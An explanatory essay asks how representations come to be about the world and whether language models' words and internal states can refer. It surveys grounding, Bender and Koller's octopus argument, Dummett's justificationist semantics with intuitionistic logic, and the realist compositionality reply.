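# How representations come to be about the world, and whether a language model's internal states can refer

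## What connects a representation to what it is about

A representation is something that stands for something else. Maps, photographs and sentences are representations, and so, on most accounts, are beliefs and some brain states. Philosophers have wondered since antiquity how representations come to be about things. Recently they have begun to ask this about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are trained largely on text and produce fluent sentences containing words like "Napoleon" and "electron". To decide whether those sentences are about Napoleon and electrons or only seem so to readers, we need some idea of what makes any representation be about something.

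### The correlation problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001, last revised July 2025) gives the example of a cosmologist who says, "The entropy of the Big Bang was remarkably low." (Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder.) Her statement is true if and only if the entropy of the Big Bang was remarkably low. This pairs a string of English words with a condition of the universe billions of years ago, which no speaker witnessed and which would have been the same if language had never arisen. If "low" had come to mean what "high" means now, the same string would be true in the opposite circumstances. So something other than the shapes of the words must fix the pairing.

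The Representation Problem, as the encyclopedia calls it, is the puzzle of what connects a representation to what it is about. "The correlation problem" is also a good name, because the puzzle is to explain the correlation between representations and the states of affairs they portray.

"Correlation" here means the pairing of each sentence with a circumstance, not the statistical relation in which two quantities vary together over many cases, as height and weight do. The Big Bang is a single case, so the cosmologist's sentence has nothing to vary with. If she had said that the entropy was remarkably high, her sentence would still have been paired with a state of affairs, but one that never obtained. Some philosophers think that statistical covariation helps establish the pairing, but that is a theory about the correlation, not part of the word's meaning.

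The question of whether something "really represents" anything can mean several things. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates the question of status, or what makes something a representation at all, from the question of content, or what it represents. On status, river pebbles represent nothing, some activity in the brain's visual pathways probably does represent something, and theorists still argue over the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Tree rings are an awkward case because an onlooker can learn the tree's age from them, but nothing in the tree reads them, so they represent nothing to the tree.

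The content question is why an item, assuming it is a representation, represents one thing rather than another. Place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular spot, are a standard example. Many researchers hold that the firing represents the place rather than, say, the day of the week, and a theory of content should explain why they are right.

Recording a cell's activity is not enough to establish what that activity represents. Suppose a researcher finds a cell that fires whenever a rat enters one corner of its box. The firing might represent the corner or the smell there, or it might be a by-product that the rest of the brain never uses. A theory of content specifies what would have to hold for the firing to represent the corner, but the researcher would still have to find out whether it does hold. This problem is especially clear with language models. A researcher with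 full access to a model can read every number inside it, which is far more than anyone gets from a rat, and still disagree with a colleague about what the numbers represent.

### Content, vehicles and mistakes

The *content* of a mental state is what the state represents. When you see a cab coming towards you, the content of your mental state is that a cab is approaching. Content can also be less than a whole state of affairs. The content of the concept *dog* is dogs, or the property of being a dog. *Reference* is the relation between a word or an internal state and the thing it stands for, such as the relation between the word "Paris" and the city. A *truth condition* is how the world must be for a sentence to be true. The truth condition of "It is raining here now" is that rain is falling at the place and time of speaking. A person in a windowless room can know this condition without knowing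 whether it is met.

The *vehicle* of a representation is the physical or computational item that carries its content. The vehicle of a handwritten shopping list is ink, and if someone copies the list into a phone, a different vehicle carries the same content. Cognitive scientists also use the word to discuss a pattern of neural activity without committing themselves on whether it has content.

If a hidden red bulb lights a white wall and you take the wall to be red, that is a case of *misrepresentation*. Such cases rule out the simplest solution to the correlation problem, which is that a representation is about whatever caused it. A white wall under a red bulb caused your state, so on this view your state would be about a white wall under a red bulb, and you would not be mistaken. The same reasoning applies to every representation, so none could ever be wrong.

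A solution must also allow for beliefs about things like tree spirits, which presumably do not exist and so have never caused a belief. It must allow the sight of a cab to be about the cab in the street, not the light on the retina or an intermediate stage in the brain, although these are links in the same causal chain. And it must allow for representation running only one way, since a map can represent Paris without Paris representing the map. Resemblance runs both ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* lists that symmetry among the arguments that persuaded philosophers that the mind cannot represent the world merely by resembling it.

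### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, say that these models usually have between ten billion and a trillion parameters.

Before text reaches the model, a program cuts it into *tokens*, which may be words or pieces of words. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, "metaphysics" is three tokens: "met", "aph" and "ysics". The network then assigns each token a *vector*, a long list of numbers that one can think of as a position in a space with many dimensions. Training moves the vectors of words that occur in similar contexts towards each other, so that "age" ends up near "epoch" and far from "coffee". Directions in the space can matter too. In Word2Vec, a system from 2013, taking the vector for "king",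 subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen".

Word2Vec gave each word one fixed vector, so "bank" had the same vector in texts about rivers and texts about money. Most current models use the transformer, a 2017 design that avoids this limitation. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called self-attention adjusts every token's vector based on the tokens before it, giving some more weight than others. After a few layers, "bank" has a different vector in a text about rivers than in a text about loans. These intermediate vectors are the model's *activations*, or internal states. The network computes them anew for each input, whereas its parameters are fixed after training.

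At the top of the stack the network turns the last vector into a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It can write a whole essay by repeating these steps.

The parameters start out random, and so do the predictions. In *pretraining*, the network processes a stretch of real text such as "The cat is on the", and the training program compares its probabilities with the token that came next, perhaps "mat". The program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that "mat" would have been a little more probable. This process uses only text and involves no actual cats or mats. It is repeated billions of times. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, was trained on two trillion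 tokens.

Pretraining rewards likely continuations of a text, whether or not they are true or useful. Developers therefore usually add training by feedback. In the best-known version, people rank several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and a second network learns to predict their rankings. Developers then use its predictions as a score to adjust the first network's parameters, which rewards responses that people prefer.

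To conclude that a system cannot refer to anything because it only predicts tokens is to commit what Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy. The same reasoning would show that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings, or that a brain cannot think because it is only neurons firing. Each low-level description is correct, but it would take a further argument to show that the operations, organised as they are, do not also amount to reference, harmony or thought.

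### Words, internal states and speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask which of two cases a model's output is more like. They build both on an example of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's. In the first, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He is wrong, since Kurt Gödel proved it, but he is wrong about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. In the second, ants wandering over sand happen to trace the same sentence. The ants have made no mistake about Peano, because they have not said anything about him.

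*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) is about the words a model produces, and it argues that none of them has meaning, just as marks that ants happen to leave in sand have none. This includes "and", even though the word stands for no object and a model may use it in perfect accord with the rules of logic.

Mandelkern and Linzen leave aside whether the model itself refers, as a speaker does. Even in ordinary talk, a speaker can refer to one thing while her words refer to another. In an example of Saul Kripke's from 1977, two people see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones, and remark that Jones is raking the leaves. The name refers to Jones, but they are talking about Smith. A printed book is a more extreme case, because its words refer to things even though the book is not a speaker.

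Unlike a book, a language model computes vectors between reading and writing, and these might be about things too. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a model's internal states and outputs can be about the world independently of anyone's interpretation. They explicitly do not claim that such a model understands language or performs linguistic acts. That restraint is sensible, because in people too, meaningful speech and internal representation can occur without each other. Somebody who reads a Finnish sentence aloud from a phrasebook without understanding it produces meaningful words, though nothing in her head is about their subject. Conversely, early stages of vision may represent edges and colours without using language.

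Much of this literature is about "grounding", a word for which Coelho Mollo and Millière count five uses. A representation may be connected to a thing in the world (referential grounding), to sensory and motor representations in the same system, to other words, or to entries in a database. Speakers in a conversation also "ground" what they say when they check that they have understood each other. Only referential grounding bears directly on the correlation problem. Linking the word "football" to a stored image of a football ties one representation to another, and one can still ask what makes the image an image of a football. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives a more recent version of the question about internal states. People can refer to Napoleon without having met him because language already carries traces of earlier speakers' dealings with the world. On this view, the remaining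 question is whether a network can turn that publicly established reference into numerical structure that it can use.

It is hard to say who the speaker would be. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews the candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers has considered. One is the model itself, which is an abstract object and behaves very differently from one context to the next. Another is a particular piece of hardware running the model, which is at least concrete. A third is the "virtual instance", the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. But a chatbot service may switch models halfway through a conversation, which would give the user two interlocutors without her noticing. Chalmers therefore prefers the "thread", the sequence of instances that carry on the conversation. *Where is the Mind?* favors the virtual instance, even where the model changes. Anyone who claims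 that "the system" refers to Paris has to choose among these candidates, though the choice may not matter to whether the word "Paris" refers.

### The octopus

The standard challenge to the idea that a language model's internal states can refer comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define *form* as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. They define *meaning* as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent that $e$ can be used to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering $i$ from $e$. They use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings. Such a system is given expressions but no communicative intents, and they argue that it cannot learn the relation between them from expressions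 alone, however many it is given.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. This works as long as A chats about her day. Then she sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with building one. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it recalls that B tended to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!" and sends that. A may well accept the reply, because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear attacks A, and she begs for advice on making a weapon from some sticks. The octopus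 cannot help her, and she would discover the deception if she survived long enough. When Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

The story contains a prediction, that the octopus will eventually be found out, and a claim, that its messages mean nothing even while it fools the islanders. Later evidence has weakened the prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière observed in 2023 that models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and they retell the story with an octopus that the islanders might never catch. The claim about meaning can survive this change, since one can still feel that an undetected octopus is only shuffling signals. But Bender and Koller had relied on the prediction. They held that a system with access to form alone would fail a sensitive enough test because it could not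 connect its words to the world. Without those failures, the claim needs a theory of meaning to support it. Mandelkern and Linzen point to another gap. The octopus argument concerns whether a system can *learn* how words relate to the world, and a word might stand in that relation even if its user never learned how.

Training on form alone is also rarer than it sounds. In a companion example, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. The model should be unable to run a program when asked. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller granted that a learner could learn the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, and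 they counted this as partial grounding, beyond form.

They also exempt systems that learn from text together with photographs or other data about the world, as many systems now do. Many also use tools to run code, search the web or operate other software, and get the results back. The text-only model is therefore the hardest case for anyone who thinks that a model's words or states can refer, and it is no longer typical. But images may help less than one would expect. An image reaches the network as an array of numbers, and training on captioned images places the vector for a picture of a dog near the vector for "a dog". Explaining what makes either vector about dogs raises the correlation problem again, and Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

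### The candidate answers

On use-based theories, a sentence gets its meaning from its justification conditions, the publicly recognised circumstances in which speakers may assert it. Realists reply that a sentence can have a truth condition that nobody could ever detect, and that speakers grasp it by understanding the words and how they combine. On historical theories, "Peano" refers to Peano because the community's use of the name leads back to him. Functional or conceptual-role theories locate content in the inferences and other relations among a system's representations, and some related views add that the structure among representations must match a structure among things. Causal-informational theories ground content in what a state carries information about, and teleological theories in what evolution or learning has given some mechanism the function of indicating. Some philosophers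 hold that no word means anything unless a speaker with the right intentions uses it.

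## The view that use and justification conditions set up the link

Michael Dummett (1925–2011), an Oxford philosopher and logician, developed the best-known version of the view that use pairs sentences with states of affairs. In *The Philosophical Basis of Intuitionistic Logic*, Dummett (1978) compares a statement to a chess piece. A bishop gets all its powers from rules, such as the rule that it moves diagonally, and neither the wood nor the players' private thoughts add anything. Two players who agree about every move a bishop may make have nothing left to disagree about. Similarly, Dummett thinks that two people who agree completely about how to use a statement agree about its meaning, which cannot include anything "lying solely in the mind of the individual who apprehends that meaning". He wrote this about mathematics, but he argued that it holds for every kind of statement.

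"Use" needs narrowing, since people also use sentences to joke and to fill silences. Dummett gave assertion the central place. His 1959 essay "Truth" relies on the idea that truth is something we aim at, according to Ask Philosopher's short summary, *Michael Dummett’s ‘Truth’* (2017). Dummett compares truth with winning. Someone could memorise which final positions in chess count as wins and still not know what winning is, if nobody had told her that players try to win. Similarly, a list that pairs each sentence with the circumstances in which it is true leaves out that speakers try to assert true sentences and avoid false ones. A theory of meaning has to explain how truth relates to that practice.

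The essay's best-known example is "Jones was brave", said of a man who never faced combat or any other danger. Dummett argues that if the sentence is true, it must be true because of the sort of fact we learned to treat as justifying it, such as something Jones did or said. Many people feel that even without such a fact, Jones must have been either brave or not brave, because something in his character must have settled how he would have behaved under fire. Dummett replies that this feeling does not show what his being brave or not brave would consist in.

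### How grounds for assertion give a sentence its content

Children learn to say "There are twelve coins in the jar" after counting. Adults also accept other grounds, such as the weight of the coins or the word of a bank clerk. Dummett treats the most direct method, here counting, as the "canonical" one. The others are good grounds because they show that a count would have given twelve. The shared practice of asserting the sentence on these grounds, and withdrawing it when a count gives a different number, pairs it with a state of the jar. The same goes for the cosmologist's sentence about the Big Bang, which she and her colleagues assert in response to measurements and calculations they have agreed to accept as grounds, not to the Big Bang itself.

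Realists agree with Dummett that counting is a good way to find out how many coins there are, but they think we understand why it is a good test because we already grasp what it is for there to be twelve coins. Dummett holds that knowing a sentence's meaning consists in being able to recognise when it has been confirmed or refuted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* calls this account "justificationist semantics", which is Dummett's own name for it.

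It also reports one of Dummett's arguments for reversing the order. Suppose that overnight everything yellow became orange and everything orange became yellow, while a change in our minds swapped how the two colors looked to us. We would wake up and go on calling lemons yellow. On the realist's account, what we said about lemons would now be false, although our assertions would serve every purpose as well as before. Speakers would then be aiming at something that made no difference to them. If the realist replies that the words "yellow" and "orange" have changed their meanings, then meanings can change without any change in what anyone does. Dummett finds both results unacceptable. But his argument needs a change that nobody could discover, and someone with a spectrometer could discover this one, because lemons that had really turned orange would reflect different light. We would have to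 suppose that the instruments gave wrong readings too, and a realist may then feel that widespread, unnoticed error is just what one should expect.

Dummett distinguishes truth from justification, for good reasons. Someone who bets that a horse will win may have no grounds and still turn out to be right. A sentence can also occur unasserted inside a longer one, as "it rained" does in "If it rained, the match is off", and we need to know what it contributes there. Gaifman (1996), in *Is the "Bottom-Up" Approach from the Theory of Meaning to Metaphysics Possible?*, traces how Dummett's position developed. In earlier work, including "What Is a Theory of Meaning? (II)" (1976), he preferred to build the theory of meaning on verification or warranted assertion instead of truth. By 1991 he accepted that understanding a sentence is knowing when it is true, provided that one then explains truth through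 what speakers could in principle recognise. Vignolo (2010), in *Meaning, Classical Logic and Semantic Realism*, points out that someone who holds that meaning is use need not accept Dummett's position. They can separate meaning from truth, and then their theory of meaning does not commit them to any limit on truth.

### Proofs of "or", "not" and "there is"

In mathematics, the ground for asserting a statement is a proof, so it is easiest to see there what the theory implies. Dummett borrowed the logic of the intuitionists, a school that the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer (1881–1966) founded. Brouwer held that mathematicians construct numbers in their own minds. Dummett was unpersuaded by this, because it makes the meaning of a mathematical word private to each mathematician. He did accept the intuitionists' idea that a mathematical statement is true only if we can have a proof of it.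 That idea needs an account of what counts as a proof of a compound statement, and Brouwer's student Arend Heyting supplied one:

- A proof of "$A$ or $B$" is a proof of $A$ or a proof of $B$.
- A proof of "if $A$ then $B$" is a procedure that turns any proof of $A$ into a proof of $B$.
- A proof of "not $A$" is a procedure that turns any proof of $A$ into a contradiction.
- A proof of "there is an $x$ such that $F(x)$" gives a particular object and a proof that $F$ holds of it.

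An intuitionist can assert a statement before she has a proof, as long as she has a method guaranteed to deliver one. For example, she can assert that 1,000,003 is either prime or not prime before doing the arithmetic, because testing every smaller number as a divisor would prove one or the other.

Goldbach's conjecture ($G$), by contrast, states that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Nobody has proved it or found a counterexample, and nobody has a method that is sure to do either. By Heyting's clause, a proof of "$G$ or not $G$" requires a proof of $G$ or a proof of "not $G$". We have neither, so an intuitionist does not assert "$G$ or not $G$". In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, one may assert it because "$A$ or not $A$" holds for every sentence $A$ (the law of excluded middle). This law rests on the principle of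 bivalence, that every statement is either true or false.

It does not follow that $G$ falls into a gap between truth and falsity. The intuitionist cannot say that either. Suppose that someone did prove "not ($G$ or not $G$)". A proof of $G$ would also be a proof of "$G$ or not $G$" and would contradict this, so we would have a way of turning any proof of $G$ into a contradiction. By the clause for "not", that is a proof of "not $G$". But a proof of "not $G$" is also a proof of "$G$ or not $G$", so we have a contradiction anyway. This establishes

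$$\neg\neg(G \lor \neg G)$$

even for an intuitionist. Classical mathematicians would cancel the two negations and get excluded middle back. Heyting's clauses do not allow this, because a proof that nobody can refute a statement need not contain a proof of the statement.

This helped Dummett answer a worry raised by Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose later work had given him the idea that meaning is use. Wittgenstein imagined a realist and an idealist, each raising children to share their view. All the children learn to use words for tables and chairs in the same way, but the realist's children learn to say that physical objects exist independently of our perceptions, while the idealist's learn to deny it and say that objects exist only when perceived. Wittgenstein asked whether they differ only in their battle-cry. The intuitionist and the classical mathematician clearly differ in more than that,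 since they accept different proofs. In *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics*, Dummett (1991) also rejects Wittgenstein's belief that philosophy should only describe our practices. He thinks a theory of meaning can give us reason to stop reasoning in ways nearly everyone accepts.

The clause for "or" is harder to apply outside mathematics. Suppose a woman sees a child run across the street, cannot see the child clearly, and says, "A boy or a girl is running across the street." She has no ground for either half, yet it would be absurd to tell her not to say it. Dummett suggests that she could have looked more closely and then been in a position to assert one half. He admits that it is hard to say exactly what "could have" means here.

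### Two irrational numbers

An irrational number, such as $\sqrt{2}$, is one that we cannot write as a fraction of whole numbers. Are there irrational numbers $a$ and $b$ such that $a^b$ is rational? A well-known classical argument considers $\sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}$. If this number is rational, then $a = \sqrt{2}$ and $b = \sqrt{2}$ are a pair of the kind we want. If it is irrational, then we can take $a = \sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}$ and $b = \sqrt{2}$, because

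$$\left(\sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}\right)^{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}^{\,\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}^{\,2} = 2.$$

Either way there is such a pair. But the argument does not tell us which of the two pairs it is.

In 1928 nobody had proved whether $\sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}$ is rational. A classical mathematician could still say that it is either rational or irrational, and conclude that at least one of the two pairs works. An intuitionist could accept that the first pair works if the number is rational and that the second works if it is irrational. She could also derive a contradiction from the supposition that neither pair works. But she could not assert that one pair or the other works, because she had no proof for either pair and no method that was sure to produce one. She also could not use this argument to show that such numbers exist. She would ask for an actual pair of numbers, which the blog Mathematics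 and Computation (2009) calls "witnesses".

The intuitionist of 1928 could have found witnesses elsewhere. Let $a = \sqrt{2}$ and $b = \log_2 9$, the power of 2 that gives 9. Then $a^b = 3$. To see that $b$ is irrational, suppose that $b = p/q$ for positive whole numbers $p$ and $q$. Then $2^p = 9^q$, which is impossible because the left side is even and the right side is odd. So she had no reason to doubt that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational, but she objected to one way of arguing for it. Intuitionists often prove the same theorems as classical mathematicians in a different way, so it can be easy to exaggerate the disagreement.

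The question about $\sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}$ belongs to the seventh problem on the list that the mathematician David Hilbert put forward in 1900. The problem concerns transcendental numbers, which are not solutions of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. All other numbers are called algebraic. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, Rodion Kuzmin proved in 1930 that $2^{\sqrt{2}}$ is transcendental. Its square root, $\sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}$, must then be transcendental too. Every transcendental number is irrational, so Kuzmin's proof was already enough to pick out the second pair. A. O. Gelfond published the general result in 1934, and Th. Schneider published an independent proof in 1935. *The Gelfond-Schneider Theorem* states that if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are algebraic, $\alpha$ is neither 0 nor 1, and $\beta$ is not rational, then any value of $\alpha^\beta$ is transcendental.

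With $\alpha = \beta = \sqrt{2}$, the theorem shows that $\sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}$ is irrational. Both mathematicians can now assert that the second pair works and the first does not. The classical mathematician would say that Kuzmin and Gelfond discovered which half of a true "or" statement was true. The intuitionist would say that they provided the first grounds for asserting the statement. The theorem doesn't settle which description is right, and Goldbach's conjecture is still neither proved nor refuted.

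### The manifestation argument

So far we have seen what follows if grounds for assertion fix meaning. Dummett's main argument that they do is the *manifestation argument*, which aims to show that use gives a speaker no way to display a grasp of anything more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism* sets it out as a derivation of a contradiction from semantic realism, the view that a sentence can be true or false even if nobody could ever find out which. The version below is shorter and applies to a single sentence:

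> $S$: Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he took the hemlock.

1. We understand $S$.
2. $S$ has a truth condition that may hold or fail to hold although nobody could find out which. (This is the realist's claim, assumed in order to refute it.)
3. To understand a sentence is to know its truth condition.
4. So we know this undetectable truth condition. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
5. Understanding a sentence consists in practical abilities that speakers can show in using it.
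6. So our knowledge of the undetectable truth condition consists in practical abilities that we can show in using $S$. (From 3, 4 and 5.)
7. No practical ability in using $S$ shows knowledge of an undetectable truth condition.
8. So we do not understand $S$, which contradicts 1. (From 6 and 7.)
9. So we should reject 2. $S$ has no such truth condition.

Premise 5 comes from Wittgenstein, who thought that understanding is closer to a skill than to an inner state. The premise is very plausible for some simple sentences. Crispin Wright, a British philosopher who has defended and extended Dummett's arguments, imagines a language with only words for pointing at food and words for tastes. A speaker shows that she understands "This is bitter" by tasting the food and then accepting or rejecting the sentence. In this case, we are not tempted to say that she must also know something she could never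 show.

We can't check $S$ by tasting something, but a competent speaker can still do a good deal with the sentence. She can say what would count as evidence, such as a note from a gaoler who listened at the door, and she can recognise that nothing she has read bears on the matter. She knows that $S$ implies that Socrates slept that night, and that a report of his lying awake until dawn would count against it. If a friend says that he believes $S$, she will expect him to have a reason and will wonder what it is. Wright gives a general list of such abilities and observes that we can describe all of them without mentioning an undetectable truth condition. The case for premise 7 is that if we can describe everything a speaker does with $S$ in terms of grounds and consequences, then adding that she also knows an undetectable truth condition explains nothing further.

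A realist may suggest that her willingness to say "Either he sneezed or he didn't" shows a grasp of undetectable truth, because we show that grasp by reasoning according to classical logic. Dummett's answer in *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics*, on Gaifman's account, is that a person can be trained in a formal practice without knowing what it is about. Classical reasoning would then be evidence only of good training. This is a fair point about reasoning in general, but it also applies to the taste words, since we could train somebody to say "bitter" at the right moments. Dummett therefore needs a way to separate the abilities that show understanding from those that might be mere drill. Gaifman accepts that there is some distinction but doubts that anyone can make it sharp enough for Dummett's purposes.

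The argument does not imply that $S$ is meaningless, since $S$ has whatever meaning its grounds give it. An anti-realist who follows the intuitionists says only that we have no warrant at present for asserting "$S$ or not $S$", not that there was no fact of the matter about the sneeze.

Even that may go further than Dummett finally went. He came to see statements about the past as a special difficulty, because the chance to check them can disappear. A mathematician who has a method of proof today will still have it next year, but somebody outside Socrates' cell could have listened for the sneeze on only one night. If $S$ were true only because of evidence that a speaker has now, then an event that one witness remembered would stop having happened when the witness died. Dummett rejected this. He argued that finding things out is a joint enterprise and that the community engaged in it includes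 the dead. In his Gifford Lectures of 1996–97 he proposed that a statement is true if and only if we are, or were, in a position to establish it. In the Dewey Lectures of 2002 he went further, proposing that a statement is true if and only if someone suitably placed would have been able to establish it. On that account $S$ seems to be true or false after all, because a listener beside the bed would have either heard a sneeze or not. The argument would then apply only to sentences that nobody could have checked from anywhere.

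Another worry is that Dummett's own theory may not meet the requirement. Intuitionists treat every statement of the form "$n$ is prime" as true or false, because a finite calculation would settle it. But with a few stacked exponents we can write down numbers so large that the calculation might need more symbols than there are elementary particles and more steps than there are nanoseconds in the life of the solar system. Gaifman asks what a speaker could do to show that she knows what it is for such a number to be prime, given that she cannot carry out the test. Dummett would reply that she could do so "in principle", but the only basis for saying this is that the number of steps is finite. Realists and intuitionists both assume that a procedure can be repeated any finite number of times and then has a definite result, whether or not anyone could ever learn it. They disagree about extending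 this assumption to infinite collections. Gaifman concludes that this is a dispute about the foundations of mathematics, which a theory of meaning cannot settle. The objection is strong because "could in principle recognise" was supposed to mark a limit on what speakers can grasp, and for large finite numbers no actual speaker comes near that limit.

### Learning a language

Dummett's second argument, the *acquisition argument*, is about how people learn to understand a sentence like $S$. A child learns "It's raining" from people who say it when they can see or hear rain, and who correct her when she says it on a dry day. Gradually she learns to use it on the same grounds as they do. If the meaning of $S$ depended on a state of affairs that even competent speakers could not detect, her parents could not point out an occasion on which it obtains or correct her when she was wrong about it.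 They could teach her only when people are willing to assert $S$ and what they infer from it, so she could never learn any part of its meaning that went beyond this. But children do learn to understand sentences about the distant past, so the meaning of those sentences cannot go beyond what can be taught in this way.

The usual realist reply is that the child learns the words in $S$ and the ways of combining them, rather than learning $S$ as a whole. The argument also assumes that she has to work out every meaning from what she observes of other people's speech, and so can only arrive at meanings that show up in it. Many linguists and psychologists reject this assumption. They follow Noam Chomsky in thinking that children unconsciously know the principles of language before they hear any. Dummett thought that this was at best a hypothesis to explain our use of language, and that a philosophical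 account of meaning should organize facts that are already open to view.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments on infants as evidence against Dummett. Psychologists recorded where four-month-old babies prefer to look and found that they seem to represent a partly hidden object as continuing behind the screen that hides it. The encyclopedia takes this to show that very young children already represent situations that cannot be verified. The babies do seem to represent something they cannot see at that moment, but anyone can remove the screen and look, so this is not the kind of situation that Dummett thought we could not represent. The finding does make it less plausible that children get all their concepts from the speech of adults, and to that extent it weakens the acquisition argument.

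### Why the evidence has to be public

Both arguments rely on what speakers do in front of one another. Dummett argues that the link between $S$ and Socrates' sneeze could not be something in the brain that a neuroscientist might find one day, because we use sentences to communicate. Suppose that two people use "bitter" in the same way in every situation but mean different things by it because their neurons differ. They would misunderstand each other whenever they used the word, and no conversation could reveal this. Each of us would then be taking it on trust that others mean what we mean. Dummett concludes that whatever belongs to the meaning of a word must be open to everyone who speaks the language. Facts about the brain were not open to speakers in this way, since people understood one another long before anyone could examine a living brain.

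Some psychological work suggests that outward use can leave out part of what people grasp. In one kind of experiment, university students judge arguments such as "All vehicles have wheels; boats are vehicles; so boats have wheels." The conclusion follows from the premises, but most students say it does not, presumably because they know that boats have no wheels. Their answers alone would suggest that they do not understand the logic. In 2012, the psychologist Wim De Neys reviewed more sensitive measurements. When people work on such arguments, their skin conductance rises, they look back at the premises more often, and a brain area associated with detecting conflict is more active than when they judge an ordinary argument with a believable conclusion. They also take longer and are less confident. De Neys infers that they detect the logical conflict but cannot overcome their reluctance to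 accept a false conclusion.

This shows that a person can recognise a logical relation and still give the wrong answer about it. It is less clear that this conflicts with Dummett's requirement. Other people can notice hesitation and loss of confidence, and the same students would presumably get the argument right if somebody talked them through it. Besides, the psychologists could treat the readings as signs of logical insight only because they already knew which arguments are valid.

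### Is the requirement a form of behaviourism?

On the usual reading, Dummett's requirement reduces meaning to behaviour and places him close to the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who wrote that in psychology one may choose whether to be a behaviourist, but that "in linguistics one has no choice". His reason would be that I can observe only what you do, so I could not know your meaning if it were anything more. Critics who read Dummett this way, including Chomsky, reject the requirement along with behaviourism. They regard understanding as a mental state that speech expresses imperfectly.

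In *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics*, Dummett insists that understanding is conscious, and that a speaker is not like someone carrying out a suggestion made under hypnosis. He wants an account of understanding that does not take understanding for granted. If we explain the word "red" by saying that a speaker must know that it applies to red things, we presuppose that she already has the concept *red*. Dummett wants us to say instead that in ordinary light she accepts "This is red" when the thing in front of her is red, and rejects it when it is not. The theorist uses the word "red" to describe her ability but does not assume that she grasps the concept. John McDowell argued that no such account can succeed, because it either describes mere behaviour and leaves out the speaker's mind, or tacitly relies on something hidden in her mind, which Dummett wanted to avoid.

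In 1998 the philosopher Sanford Shieh defended another reading of the requirement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes as conceptual. On his account the requirement comes from the connections among our ideas of meaning, assertion and justification, and has nothing to do with how we find out what other people mean. Shieh argues that we cannot form a clear conception of two speakers who attach different meanings to a sentence but agree about everything that would justify asserting it. If he is right, rejecting behaviourism does not help the realist, and neither does adding brain states and private thoughts to the evidence, because it would still be unclear what the difference in meaning was supposed to be. A realist would have to describe two people who agree about all the evidence that could bear on Socrates' sneeze, and then explain what one of them means by the sentence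 that the other does not.

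## The realist view that truth conditions can outrun evidence

Realists think we can understand the sentence "Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he took the hemlock," even though they agree that nobody will ever find out whether it is true. You know who Socrates was, what sneezing is and what "the night before" means, so you know what would have had to happen for the sentence to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Compositionality Reply and rates it as perhaps the most persuasive answer to Dummett's manifestation argument.

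### Understanding a sentence through its words

Meaning is *compositional* if the meaning of a sentence depends only on what its words mean and how they are put together. Most philosophers of language think something like this must be true, because we understand new sentences all the time. You have probably never read that a penguin in a raincoat sneezed on a tram, but you know at once what would make it true. For a simplified version of the Socrates sentence, the realist's account goes like this:

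1. "Socrates" refers to Socrates.
2. "Sneezed that night" is true of a person if and only if that person sneezed that night.
3. A name followed by a predicate makes a true sentence if and only if the predicate is true of whatever the name refers to.
4. So "Socrates sneezed that night" is true if and only if Socrates sneezed that night.

None of these steps involves evidence. A speaker can also show that she has mastered the words, for instance by saying "Anna sneezed" when Anna sneezes across the table. Realists think it is unreasonable to demand that she show it again with the Socrates sentence, just as we don't ask someone who can add to prove it for each new pair of numbers.

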